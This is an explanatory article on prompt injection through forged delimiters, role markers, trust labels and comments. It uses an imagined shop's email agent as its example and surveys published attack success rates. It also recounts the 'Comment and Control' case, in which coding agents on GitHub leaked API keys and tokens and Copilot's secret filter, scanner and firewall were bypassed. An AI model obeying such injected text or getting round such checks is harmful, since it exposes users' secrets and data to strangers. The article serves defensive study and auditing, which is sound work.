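# Prompt injection through forged comments and delimiters in language model applications: mechanism, root causes and defences

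## How an application builds a prompt from trusted and untrusted text

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. Someone outside the application, such as the sender of an email or the owner of a web page, writes text that ends up in the model's input and makes the model follow that person's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The weakness starts with how developers build the input for a task, which usually joins their own text with text from people they have never met. Labels and special markers separate the parts. An attacker can imitate those markers, or forge a note from the developer, the user or the platform, and the model may act on the forgery.

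### A customer email on its way to the model

Suppose a kitchenware shop gets a few hundred emails a day, and its developer writes a small program that summarises each one in two sentences for the support staff. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design for such a program, in which conventional code joins the developer's task and the outside text into one input and calls the model on it as a subroutine. The developer's part is a template with a gap for the outside text.

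```
Summarise the customer email below in two sentences for the support team.

--- EMAIL ---
{email}
--- END OF EMAIL ---
```

For each email, the program fills the gap with the message body. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a new one by Friday. Those words appear between two dashed lines. The dashed lines are delimiters, strings or tokens that mark where one part of a prompt ends and another begins. They consist of ordinary characters that anyone, including the customer, can type.

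Chat models take a list of messages, and the program assigns each message a role, meaning a source. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds the request, the assistant role holds the model's own replies, and the tool role holds results from other software. The shop's program might send a system message about tone and confidentiality, followed by a user message with the filled-in template. The label "user" is slightly misleading here because the customer wrote most of the words in that message, while the person using the application is a member of staff. The program can put anyone's text in any role, so the role doesn't establish who wrote it.

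The choice of slot matters because developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. OpenAI's guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models (2025) ranks five roles, from highest to lowest, for cases where instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. This format divides what most others call the system message into a system message and a developer message, and the application's own instructions go in the developer message. Untrusted text is therefore safer in user messages, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises against placing it in developer messages, where it would give an attacker the most control.

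A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers, so it cannot take in a list of messages directly. A chat template is the fixed format that turns a list of messages with roles into one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the template often adds control tokens, which are reserved tokens that mark roles and turns. The format varies between models. For example, two chat models built on Mistral-7B use different control tokens, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

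In OpenAI's format, token number 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header (which names the role) from the content, and 200007 closes the message. In the guide's example of a short arithmetic answer, 200008 comes directly before 17 and 659, which encode the digit 2 and a plus sign. A control token is a number in the same sequence as the tokens for ordinary text, and its special effect comes from the model's training.

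After all these steps, the shop's request has become a single sequence with several authors:

| Part of the sequence, in order | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Control tokens that open a system message | Chat template |
| Standing instructions on tone and confidentiality | Developer |
| Control tokens that close that message and open a user message | Chat template |
| The request for a summary, and the first dashed line | Developer |
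| The complaint about the kettle | Customer |
| The second dashed line | Developer |
| Control tokens that close the message and open the assistant's reply | Chat template |

The last row cues the model to reply. Hugging Face warns that without such a cue, some models may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The right-hand column of the table never reaches the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, describe the input as one continuous stream of system prompts, user messages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies. "If you edit the string, you edit the model's reality," they write. They also note that providers add the role markers automatically and sanitise any that a user types, so a typed marker may reach the model as several ordinary tokens instead of the reserved one.

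Now suppose the developer lets the model open the mailbox, look up orders and send replies itself. This makes the model an agent, meaning it acts through tools. To fetch an email, it writes a call that names a tool and supplies the details. The program stops the model's writing, runs the tool, and appends the result, called tool output, to the sequence as a new message with the tool role. The model then continues from the longer sequence. The complaint about the kettle now arrives as tool output. Ye and colleagues recount that developers introduced the tool role for the results of simple function calls, and that it later became the channel for everything an agent receives from outside. The customer's words now have the lowest-ranking role, but a customer who hijacks the model can make it send emails, not just write a bad summary.

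### The name, and the comparison with databases

The kettle email is harmless. A hostile email would contain an instruction from the sender among its ordinary sentences. The sequence would then hold two instructions, and the model might follow the sender's.

Riley Goodside showed this publicly in September 2022 with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that many developers were then building on. Goodside's prompt asked for a French translation of a text that contained an order to disregard the request and output a particular sentence. GPT-3 output the sentence, and did so again after Goodside added a long warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and attributed the problem to developers assembling prompts by joining strings. Within days, Twitter users had used the same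 technique against a recruitment startup's bot that replied to posts about remote work.

Others had identified prompt injection earlier in the year. Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the report. The term appeared in a tweet of 13 May by the user @himbodhisattva, whom Willison has since credited with coining it.

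That tweet and Willison's post both drew on SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits SQL, the language programs use to send them commands. If the shop's website looked up an account by joining a fixed command to whatever name a visitor typed, a visitor could type a fragment of SQL instead and change the command that the database runs. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security organisation, recommends prepared statements. The developer first defines the whole command, with a placeholder for the name, and the program passes the name separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats anything in the placeholder as a value, so if a visitor types SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. OWASP strongly discourages the alternative of escaping, in which the program rewrites risky characters in the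 input before joining the strings, because escaping is not guaranteed to stop every attack.

Chen and colleagues group both attacks with an older one on payphones. Early telephone switches used a 2600 Hz tone, sent on the same line as the voice, to detect that a caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, and people used it to make free calls until the phone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Willison wanted a similar separation in calls to language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. But four days after the post that named prompt injection, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to beat SQL injection and having no reliable answer to prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later rejected the parallel in the title of its advice, *Prompt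 injection is not SQL injection*.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, as in Goodside's examples, the user attacks by supplying the hostile text, and the developer bears the harm. Willison's post describes a typed request that made GPT-3 reveal the developer's prompt, which a company might regard as its property.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places the injected text in content the application fetches. The user may be honest and is often the victim. In the passive routes the paper describes, the attacker leaves text on a web page or in a code repository and waits for an application to retrieve it. Email is an active route, since the attacker can send text to a chosen target. The kettle email is therefore an indirect injection,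 and the shop's staff are the honest users. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes a more harmful case, in which an email leads an agent with access to a user's mailbox to find bank statements there and share them with the attacker.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules, for instance by producing dangerous information. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two by who is involved. Jailbreaking involves a trusted model provider and an untrusted user, while prompt injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted source of data. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users by leaking private data, deleting files or sending email in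 their name.

These definitions do not match exactly. Chen and colleagues define an injection as violating the developer's goals, while Nasr and colleagues define it as departing from the user's intent. In a direct injection, the user's intent conflicts with the developer's goals. Early usage was looser, and Greshake and colleagues counted attempts to get around content restrictions as prompt injection. Willison's own test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, settles most cases by ruling out prompt injection if nobody has joined trusted and untrusted strings.

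A model's safety training may not stop prompt injection. Chen and colleagues give the example of software that scores job applications, where a weak candidate could reach the top by hiding an instruction to print the number 10. Training or filters against jailbreaks would not catch this instruction, because printing a number breaks no content rule.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. Chen and colleagues use one that fits the email assistant well. The attacker can write anything in the data part of the prompt, and knows the developer's instructions and the formatting but can't change them. An attack succeeds if the model follows the planted instruction instead of treating it as part of the data, even if the model also does its proper job. An accurate summary of the kettle complaint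 with the attacker's sentence at the end would count as a successful attack.

A stranger may well know the format, because chat templates come with the models that use them, OpenAI has published its own, and developers' prompts have been leaking since the week prompt injection got its name. Nasr and colleagues cite a much older principle of security research, that the attacker knows the design of the system, and they assume the attacker also has ample computing power. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

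They distinguish three levels of access an attacker may have to the model: its full internals, its outputs with the scores it gives to possible tokens, or only the text it generates. A customer who emails the shop probably has less access than any of these, since the summary goes to the staff. That makes a real attack harder than a laboratory one, though perhaps not by much if the shop uses a widely available model, because the customer can build a copy of the application and practise on it.

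### How researchers score a defence

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Even a low rate can be too high for an application that strangers can write to as often as they like. At 1 percent, a thousand hostile emails would produce about ten successes. The rate depends on what the testers count as the goal. In some tests the model only has to print a set phrase, and in others an agent has to carry out a harmful action. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, following each one's original evaluation procedure, and caution that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

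Researchers report utility as well as attack success rate. Utility is how well the application does its legitimate tasks, with or without an attack present. Both measures are needed because a program that refused to summarise any email would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to the shop.

The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the choice of measure. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker develops attacks against a particular defence and revises them when they fail. Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against two defences that change only the prompt: Spotlighting, which marks the border between trusted and untrusted text more heavily, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The static attacks came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents,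 and had success rates as low as 1 percent. An automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Human participants in the same study found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

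## The forms of forged delimiter and comment, and how much each adds

The simplest injection is an order placed among the customer's sentences, with nothing to suggest that it comes from anyone else. Most published attacks add a forgery that makes the order appear to come from the developer, the user or the application. Five forms of forgery recur, and the shop's email template can illustrate them all. Square brackets stand in for the attacker's words.

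| Form | What the sender puts in the email | What the forgery suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated closing delimiter | [copy of the line that ends the email] [attacker's instruction] | The email is over and the developer's text has resumed |
| Faked finished answer | [invented summary] [attacker's new task] | The summary is done and the next job has arrived |
| Forged role marker | [imitation of the marker that opens a user's turn] [attacker's instruction] | A new message has come from the user |
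| False trust label | [label presenting the text as approved] [attacker's instruction] | The application vouches for the text |
| Comment posing as the developer or user | [sentence claiming to come from one of them] [attacker's instruction] | Someone with authority has left a note |

The forms differ in what the attacker has to know. An imitated closing delimiter has to resemble the developer's format, which here means the second dashed line. A forged role marker has to resemble the chat template, which depends on the model rather than the application. A faked answer only has to fit the task, so anyone who guesses that the shop summarises its email can write a plausible one.

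A false trust label and a forged comment can make the same claim, for example that the shop's developer has approved the text. The label uses a format, such as a tag or a data field, while the comment uses ordinary sentences. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, puts the two in separate classes, partly because they call for different defences. Separating or marking the data can counter an imitated format. An ordinary sentence has no special characters to strip out, so the application has to verify the claimed authority outside the prompt.

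Attackers often combine the forms. The standard attack in *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated agent tasks, wraps its message in a tag that presents it as a notice to the model and includes a prose statement that the message comes from the user.

Damianakis and Psounis also counted how often attackers imitate structure, meaning delimiters, role markers, labels and faked turns. They labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and found imitated structure in 35 percent. The share was 76 percent in a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. Persuasion in prose, including false claims of authority, appeared in 29 percent of the benchmark templates and 67 percent of the LLMail-Inject sample. These figures count attempts, and only about 2 percent of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject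 and a similar competition achieved their objective. Still, testing a defence only on benchmark attacks exposes it to proportionally fewer forgeries than people use against a defended system.

### Forging and hiding

Forging a comment to claim authority is separate from hiding it from people. For example, a customer could put an instruction in an HTML comment in an email. Support staff would not see it on the rendered page, but the model would read it if the program passed on the raw email. This hidden text would not be forged if it were just an order with no claim about its source. A forged comment could also appear in the middle of the customer's complaint, where any member of staff could read it.

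Damianakis and Psounis treat an HTML comment as a matter of delivery, because it changes what a person sees but not the text that reaches the model. They make an exception for invisible Unicode characters that reach the model, since these alter the input itself.

The two problems need separate fixes. If the shop's program displayed every HTML comment to the staff, they could see a forged role marker inside one, but it would work on the model just as well. If the program removed every role marker, an order hidden in a comment without a role marker would still reach the model.

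### Early tests of delimiters

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, ran the first of these measurements on GPT-3. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's examples page and tried to make the model print a string of the attacker's choosing. On the most vulnerable version of GPT-3 they tested, the attack worked 43.6 percent of the time without a delimiter. A four-character delimiter raised that to 52.2 percent, and a ten-character one to 58.6 percent. A twenty-character delimiter gave 56.4 percent, within the spread of the ten-character results. The comparison varied the delimiter's length but not its resemblance to the application's own format, so it mainly shows that a visible break before the attack helped.

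The same attack succeeded between 13.8 and 30.5 percent of the time on four older or smaller versions of GPT-3. Better models were easier to hijack at that stage, but all of these models have long been superseded.

In May 2023, a training course from OpenAI and DeepLearning.AI presented delimiters as a protection against prompt injection. The developer would surround the untrusted text with three backticks, and the model was meant to treat everything inside as text to summarise. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, found that the course's own example held up, but that the model wrote a poem when the untrusted text contained the backticks followed by a request for one. Willison conceded that this forged delimiter seemed easy to guard against, since the application could strip out delimiters or generate random ones for each request.

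Willison's next attempt used untrusted text that contained an ordinary sentence, a fake summary of that sentence, and then the request for a poem. ChatGPT wrote the poem. One demonstration can't establish a success rate, but it shows that an attacker can get past a delimiter without copying, guessing or closing it.

*Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) extended the faked answer to whole invented conversations that look complete and are followed by a new task. The attack beat earlier methods on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5. The most successful variant used a conversation written for the specific task, while a variant without template markings was better at evading keyword filters.

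### Exact, near-miss and unrelated delimiters

Chen and colleagues compared several forms under the same conditions as a baseline for their own defence. They used Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open-weight models with ordinary instruction tuning and no training to resist injection. They ended the data in each of 208 sample tasks with an instruction to print a fixed word.

On Llama-7B, the injected order alone succeeded in 6 percent of cases. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions raised this to 12 percent. A faked answer with delimiters unrelated to the real ones reached 29 percent, and one with exact copies of the real delimiters reached 96 percent. Both attacks contain a faked answer, so the 67-point difference comes from copying the real delimiters. The rise from 6 to 29 percent is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of the faked answer with that of having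 any delimiters at all.

Mistral-7B was just as vulnerable to exact copies, which succeeded in 96 percent of cases, but unrelated delimiters still succeeded in 71 percent. Against that model, an attacker who didn't know the application's format would have lost only about a quarter of the success rate.

Inexact copies of the delimiters worked almost as well as exact ones. Chen and colleagues changed the number of hash marks, the capitals, the spacing or the colon, or added a typo, and the attacks still succeeded in 85 to 92 percent of cases on Llama-7B. Replacing the words in the delimiters with words of similar meaning lowered the rate to 61 percent, still twice that of unrelated delimiters. A filter that removed only exact copies would therefore have given these models little protection.

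Adding more techniques didn't always make the attack more successful. On Llama-7B, attacks with the exact delimiters succeeded 96 percent of the time, but this fell to 71 percent when the researchers added extra blank lines and an order to ignore previous instructions.

The 96 percent also depends on the sample tasks being short, which the researchers acknowledge favours the attacker. On 231 longer samples from another benchmark, covering emails, tables and web questions, the faked answer with exact delimiters succeeded only 25 percent of the time against the same undefended Llama-7B. Both models are now obsolete, so the useful part of these results is the ranking of the forms, in which exact copies succeeded more often than near misses, and near misses more often than unrelated delimiters.

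### Forged role markers in agents

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested in *ChatInject* whether text in tool output, the lowest-ranking role, could pass for text from a higher-ranking role by imitating the chat template. They wrapped a plain-text injection in role markers without changing its words, so that its opening seemed to come from the system and its instruction from the user.

They tested nine models on two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives the model a simulated tool result containing an injection and records whether the model calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs multi-step tasks and counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Six of the models had public templates, so the researchers could use those models' own markers. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

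| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, own role markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, own role markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| GPT-oss | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama-4 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.13 | 45.90 | 5.18 | 32.05 |

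GPT-oss and GLM-4.5 resisted almost every plain-text attack but followed forged role markers in a substantial share of cases, so a low success rate for plain-text attacks can be misleading. Forged markers could also keep a model from completing the user's own task. On AgentDojo, Kimi-K2 completed 71.5 percent of its legitimate tasks under the plain-text attack and 35.0 percent under the forged markers.

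Grok-2 gained only 1.2 points on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its template, which marks roles with little more than a light separator, so an imitation of it carries less authority. Models with short, explicit role markers, such as Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5, gained more. The explanation is plausible, but the models compared differ in much besides their templates. It also fits the AgentDojo results less well, because Grok-2 gained 13.2 points there, close to Llama-4's 16.2.

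The researchers also tried a longer forgery, an invented seven-turn conversation between the user and the assistant that leads up to the attacker's request. With role markers, it succeeded in 52.33 percent of InjecAgent cases on average. As plain text, it averaged about 8 percent on InjecAgent but about 20 percent on AgentDojo. Qwen-3 followed the plain-text conversation in 60.9 percent of AgentDojo cases, more often than it followed the short instruction in forged markers. Persuasive content can therefore produce some of the effect that the table attributes to structure.

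### Borrowed templates and closed models

An attacker who doesn't know which model an application uses may copy the wrong template. Chang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo by attacking each model with other models' templates. Attacks succeeded more often when the template was more similar to the model's own. Against Qwen-3, they succeeded in 47.0 percent of cases with the similar Kimi-K2 template, 19.2 percent with the dissimilar Grok-2 template, and 17.5 percent with plain text.

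Forging a template that poorly matched the model's own could make an attack less effective than using no forgery. On InjecAgent, Llama-4 followed plain-text injections in about half of cases, but every template borrowed from another model lowered that rate, to between 14.0 and 40.5 percent. GLM-4.5 followed injections that used its own template in 57.2 percent of cases, and those that used any borrowed template in at most 0.3 percent.

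Forged delimiters are much less effective when they only look like the real ones. In a further test on AgentDojo, the researchers replaced the characters of each model's template with look-alikes from elsewhere in Unicode. The attack's success rate fell from 54.8 to 17.5 percent on Qwen-3 and from 51.4 to 0.3 percent on GPT-oss, where it did no better than plain text.

The other three models were GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose makers keep their templates private, so the researchers used seven public templates from other models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 6.4 percent with plain text to 40.1 percent with the template of GPT-oss, another OpenAI model. Against Grok-3 it rose from 8.2 to 37.0 percent with the Grok-2 template. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 8.2 to only 10.3 percent with the best template, and five of the seven did worse against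 it than plain text.

Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use templates much like those of their makers' open models. The AgentDojo results for GPT-4o and Grok-3 support this. On InjecAgent, however, Google's Gemma-3 template was the most effective against Grok-3, at 50.9 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for Grok-2's template, so similarity between templates from the same maker can't be the whole explanation. Keeping a template secret gave these models limited protection. Newer models have since replaced all three, and during the experiments Grok-2 became unavailable on the service the researchers were using.

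### A marker's spelling and its token

A forged role marker can reach the model as the real control token or as ordinary tokens that spell out the same text. Attacks that reword the marker change both its text and its tokens, so they can't show which matters more.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared forged markers with identical text, encoded either as control tokens or as ordinary tokens. They ran 400 InjecAgent cases for each of two kinds of attack on four open-weight models. When the injected instruction called a harmful tool, forged markers succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B 98.2 percent of the time as control tokens and 39.7 percent as ordinary tokens. Role labels written in plain words, with no template markers, succeeded 51.6 percent of the time. Across Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, using ordinary tokens instead of control tokens lowered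 the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. The researchers checked that the extra tokens needed to spell out a marker did not cause this drop.

On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, forged markers succeeded in 84.8 percent of the harmful-tool cases as control tokens and 75.3 percent as ordinary tokens, against 20.4 percent for plain-word labels. Most of the increase over plain-word labels therefore came from the markers' spelling. The share of the risk that comes from letting untrusted text become control tokens varies greatly between models.

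### Comments that pose as the user

The evidence on forged comments comes mainly from AgentDojo's standard message, which addresses the model by name and claims to come from the user, also by name. In 2024 it clearly beat three alternatives: an order to ignore previous instructions, the phrasing used in InjecAgent, and a bare to-do item. Knowing the correct names of the user and the model added only 1.9 points, but wrong guesses weakened the attack significantly. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison and found the same winner, with correct names adding 4.1 points. Neither study shows how much the claim of identity achieves alone, because the message also sits inside a false trust label, whose separate effect is also unknown.

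*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) placed AgentDojo's forged message in records that an agent reads during ten tasks, such as the subject line of a friend's payment, and ran each task four times per model. None of the models, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted on the message. All of them acted most often on a different text, an instruction attributed to another person in the user's world. The models seem to have become resistant to a well-known attack without becoming reliable judges of whose instructions to follow. For the shop, a note that appears to come from a warehouse colleague may now be a more realistic test than one that appears to come from the user.

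### Forged turns on 2026 models

In October 2026, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues published the newest measurements in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They combined forged role markers with text in the style of a real user and placed the result in tool output. The forged markers reached the models as ordinary tokens, so the models had enough information to tell real turns from forged ones.

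A model may refuse a harmful request whoever makes it, and such a refusal says nothing about forgery. The researchers therefore also had the real user ask for the attacker's task, and compared the two rates. These are the results on AgentDojo's workspace tasks:

| Model | Carried out the task for the forged user | Carried it out for the real user | Forged rate as a share of the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
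| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

The figure above 100 percent for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error. For four of the six models, the forged user had nearly the same authority as the real one. In a simpler test with everyday tasks such as managing a calendar, the attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 percent.

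This test was easier for the attacker than standard AgentDojo, which writes tool results in a format that escapes some characters. With that format restored, GPT-5.4 still obeyed the forged user 86.6 percent as often as the real one, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, both models were vulnerable, at 82.6 and 83.6 percent.

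Edelman and colleagues also tested misleading content and forged markers separately, by asking models whether a passage had come from a tool. One version read like a user's message but had no forged markers, and the other had forged markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about the first but failed on the second, while misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than forged markers did. These results fit the argument of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that a model can mistake a text's source because of its style, but they show that markers matter too. A test that uses only one of the two could miss a model's vulnerability to the other.

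Several models in the table already have successors, but a model's age is a poor guide to its resistance. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) inserted forged role markers through a prompt template and hijacked GPT-3.5 Turbo in 97 percent of trials and the much newer GPT-4.1 mini in 96 percent. GPT-4o mini followed the injection in 68 percent of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. *INFUSE* (2026), a broader benchmark of indirect injection, found a similar lack of steady progress across 19 models. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3 percent of attacks, GPT-5.4 in 12.6 percent and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 percent.

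## Finding where untrusted comments enter an application: published cases

Since a model's resistance to forged text is hard to predict, a developer needs to know which strangers can reach the model and what one of them could do with it. An audit can answer both questions without any attack text. In 2026 Microsoft's threat intelligence team described the usual path for AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. An event such as a new comment starts the agent, the application puts the comment in the prompt, and the agent acts on the model's output in an environment that also holds secrets and tools. Following that path from one end to the other gives an audit of four steps:

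1. List every field that someone outside the organisation can write.
2. Follow each field through the code and tools to the prompt, and note the role and delimiters that surround it there.
3. Note how much of the field a human reviewer sees, and whether the reviewer sees it before the model acts.
4. List the secrets the agent can read, the tools it can use, and the places where a stranger could read its output.

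For the kitchenware shop's email agent, the first three steps might produce this table:

| Field | Who writes it | How it reaches the prompt | What staff see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email body | Any sender | The agent opens the email | The rendered text, without HTML comments |
| Subject line and sender's name | Any sender | The agent lists new emails | All of it |
| Name of an attached file | Any sender | The agent opens the email | All of it, if they look |
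| Delivery note on an order | Any customer | The agent looks up the order | Nothing, unless they open the order |

The delivery note is easy to miss because it comes from the shop's own database, but a customer typed it at the checkout. Calendar entries can also contain text that someone else wrote. In January 2026 researchers at Miggo Security planted hidden instructions for Google's Gemini in calendar invitations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

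The fourth step shows how much each of these fields matters. The shop's agent can read the whole mailbox, including other customers' addresses and any password-reset emails, and it replies to people outside the shop. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls this combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

### Three coding agents on GitHub

GitHub is a good place to try the audit because strangers write so much of its text. Anyone with an account can open an issue to report a problem with a public repository (a project's collection of files), or a pull request to propose a change to its code. GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows, in response to events like these. The machine that runs a workflow often holds API keys, which give access to paid services, and tokens, which give access to the repository.

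In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control" on three AI agents that run in this setting. Guan first found it in Anthropic's agent, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. All three vendors confirmed the findings, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports. The details below come mostly from Guan's post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces.

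| Agent | Attacker's text | What a person could see | What leaked | Where it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Pull request title | The whole title | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the workflow's log |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Issue title and comments | All of the text | Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue |
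| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Issue body | A harmless request | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | A file in a new pull request |

The first two attacks used visible text, but being visible gave little protection because the workflows started automatically when the attacker opened the pull request or issue. Copilot starts only when someone assigns it an issue, and in the Copilot attack the attacker hid the instructions.

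**Claude Code Security Review** checks proposed code changes for security flaws. Its program inserted the pull request's title into the prompt without sanitising it, so Anthropic's instructions were not securely separated from a stranger's text. Guan describes the title as breaking out of the prompt's context, which suggests that it imitated a closing delimiter. There was no second safeguard, because the program placed no limits on Claude's tools and passed on all of its environment variables, the named values that a workflow uses to supply secrets such as keys. Claude ran the commands in the title and included the keys in its review as a security finding.

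GitHub limits this attack by default because it withholds secrets from workflows when a pull request comes from a fork, meaning an outsider's own copy of the repository. Some projects override this default, and a stranger could steal secrets this way only from them. The default applies to pull requests, but the attacks on the other two agents came through issues.

Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. The company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 after establishing that the attack could also take GitHub tokens, and paid Guan $100 in November. It blocked the one command Guan had used to read the keys. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle with some changes, but had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

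The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code Security Reviewer now warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that makes workflows wait for a maintainer's approval whenever an outside contributor opens a pull request. This moves the human check in step three ahead of the model's action. It should work well against a suspicious title, which the maintainer can read, but less well against an instruction that GitHub's web page doesn't display.

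**Gemini CLI Action** responds to issues, and its prompt includes each issue's title, body and comments. Guan added a false "trusted content section" after some legitimate text, and Gemini then ignored its safety instructions and published its own API key. This is the false trust label described in the previous section. The boundary between trusted and untrusted content existed only as text in the prompt, so an outsider could imitate it convincingly. Guan also used a hostile title and a series of escalating comments, so the case doesn't show how much of the effect came from the label alone.

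Google paid $1,337 and added new warnings to the system prompt, but the agent kept the same tools. The fix therefore depends on the model giving Google's instructions more weight than the attacker's, and the original attack succeeded because the model favoured the attacker's.

**Copilot Agent** had the strongest protection of the three. An attacker could file an issue with a harmless visible request and hide further instructions in an HTML comment. The developer who assigned the issue to Copilot would see only the request, but Copilot would receive both. GitHub had added three further barriers in case the model was misled, and Guan got past them all. A filter removed secrets from the process in which Copilot ran commands, but not from two related processes that Copilot could inspect. A scanner checked outgoing changes for credentials, but recognised them only in their usual form. A firewall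 blocked most outside connections, but it had to allow GitHub itself, so the stolen credentials could be sent out in an ordinary pull request, and they were.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan showed from Copilot's code that the filter was meant to prevent this, and it paid $500 in March 2026. GitHub called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". Also in March, it published plans to narrow the scope of secrets and add a firewall for outgoing traffic in GitHub Actions, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. The firewall alone wouldn't have stopped Guan's attack, since the data never left GitHub.

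None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Scanners that look for known flaws rely on that catalogue, so a clean scan is weak evidence that an agent is safe from these attacks, which matters to anyone using an older version. The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an agreed way to disclose such flaws, which come from a model's behaviour as much as from faulty code. However, flaws in AI tools can get a CVE. The same article mentions three for flaws in another Anthropic tool that let attackers insert backdoors through the repositories it processed.

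Guan's demonstrations show that attacks through each path were possible, but not how often they would succeed. There is also some evidence that people other than researchers have tried such attacks. Microsoft observed prompt injections in public repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. One was hidden in an HTML comment. Another was presented as a feature request, and an AI bot prepared a pull request that added invisible malicious code to a project's documentation. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code could have stolen login sessions from visitors to the site. The target was a copy of a major open-source project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which attacks worked.

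### Protections that covered only some of the tools

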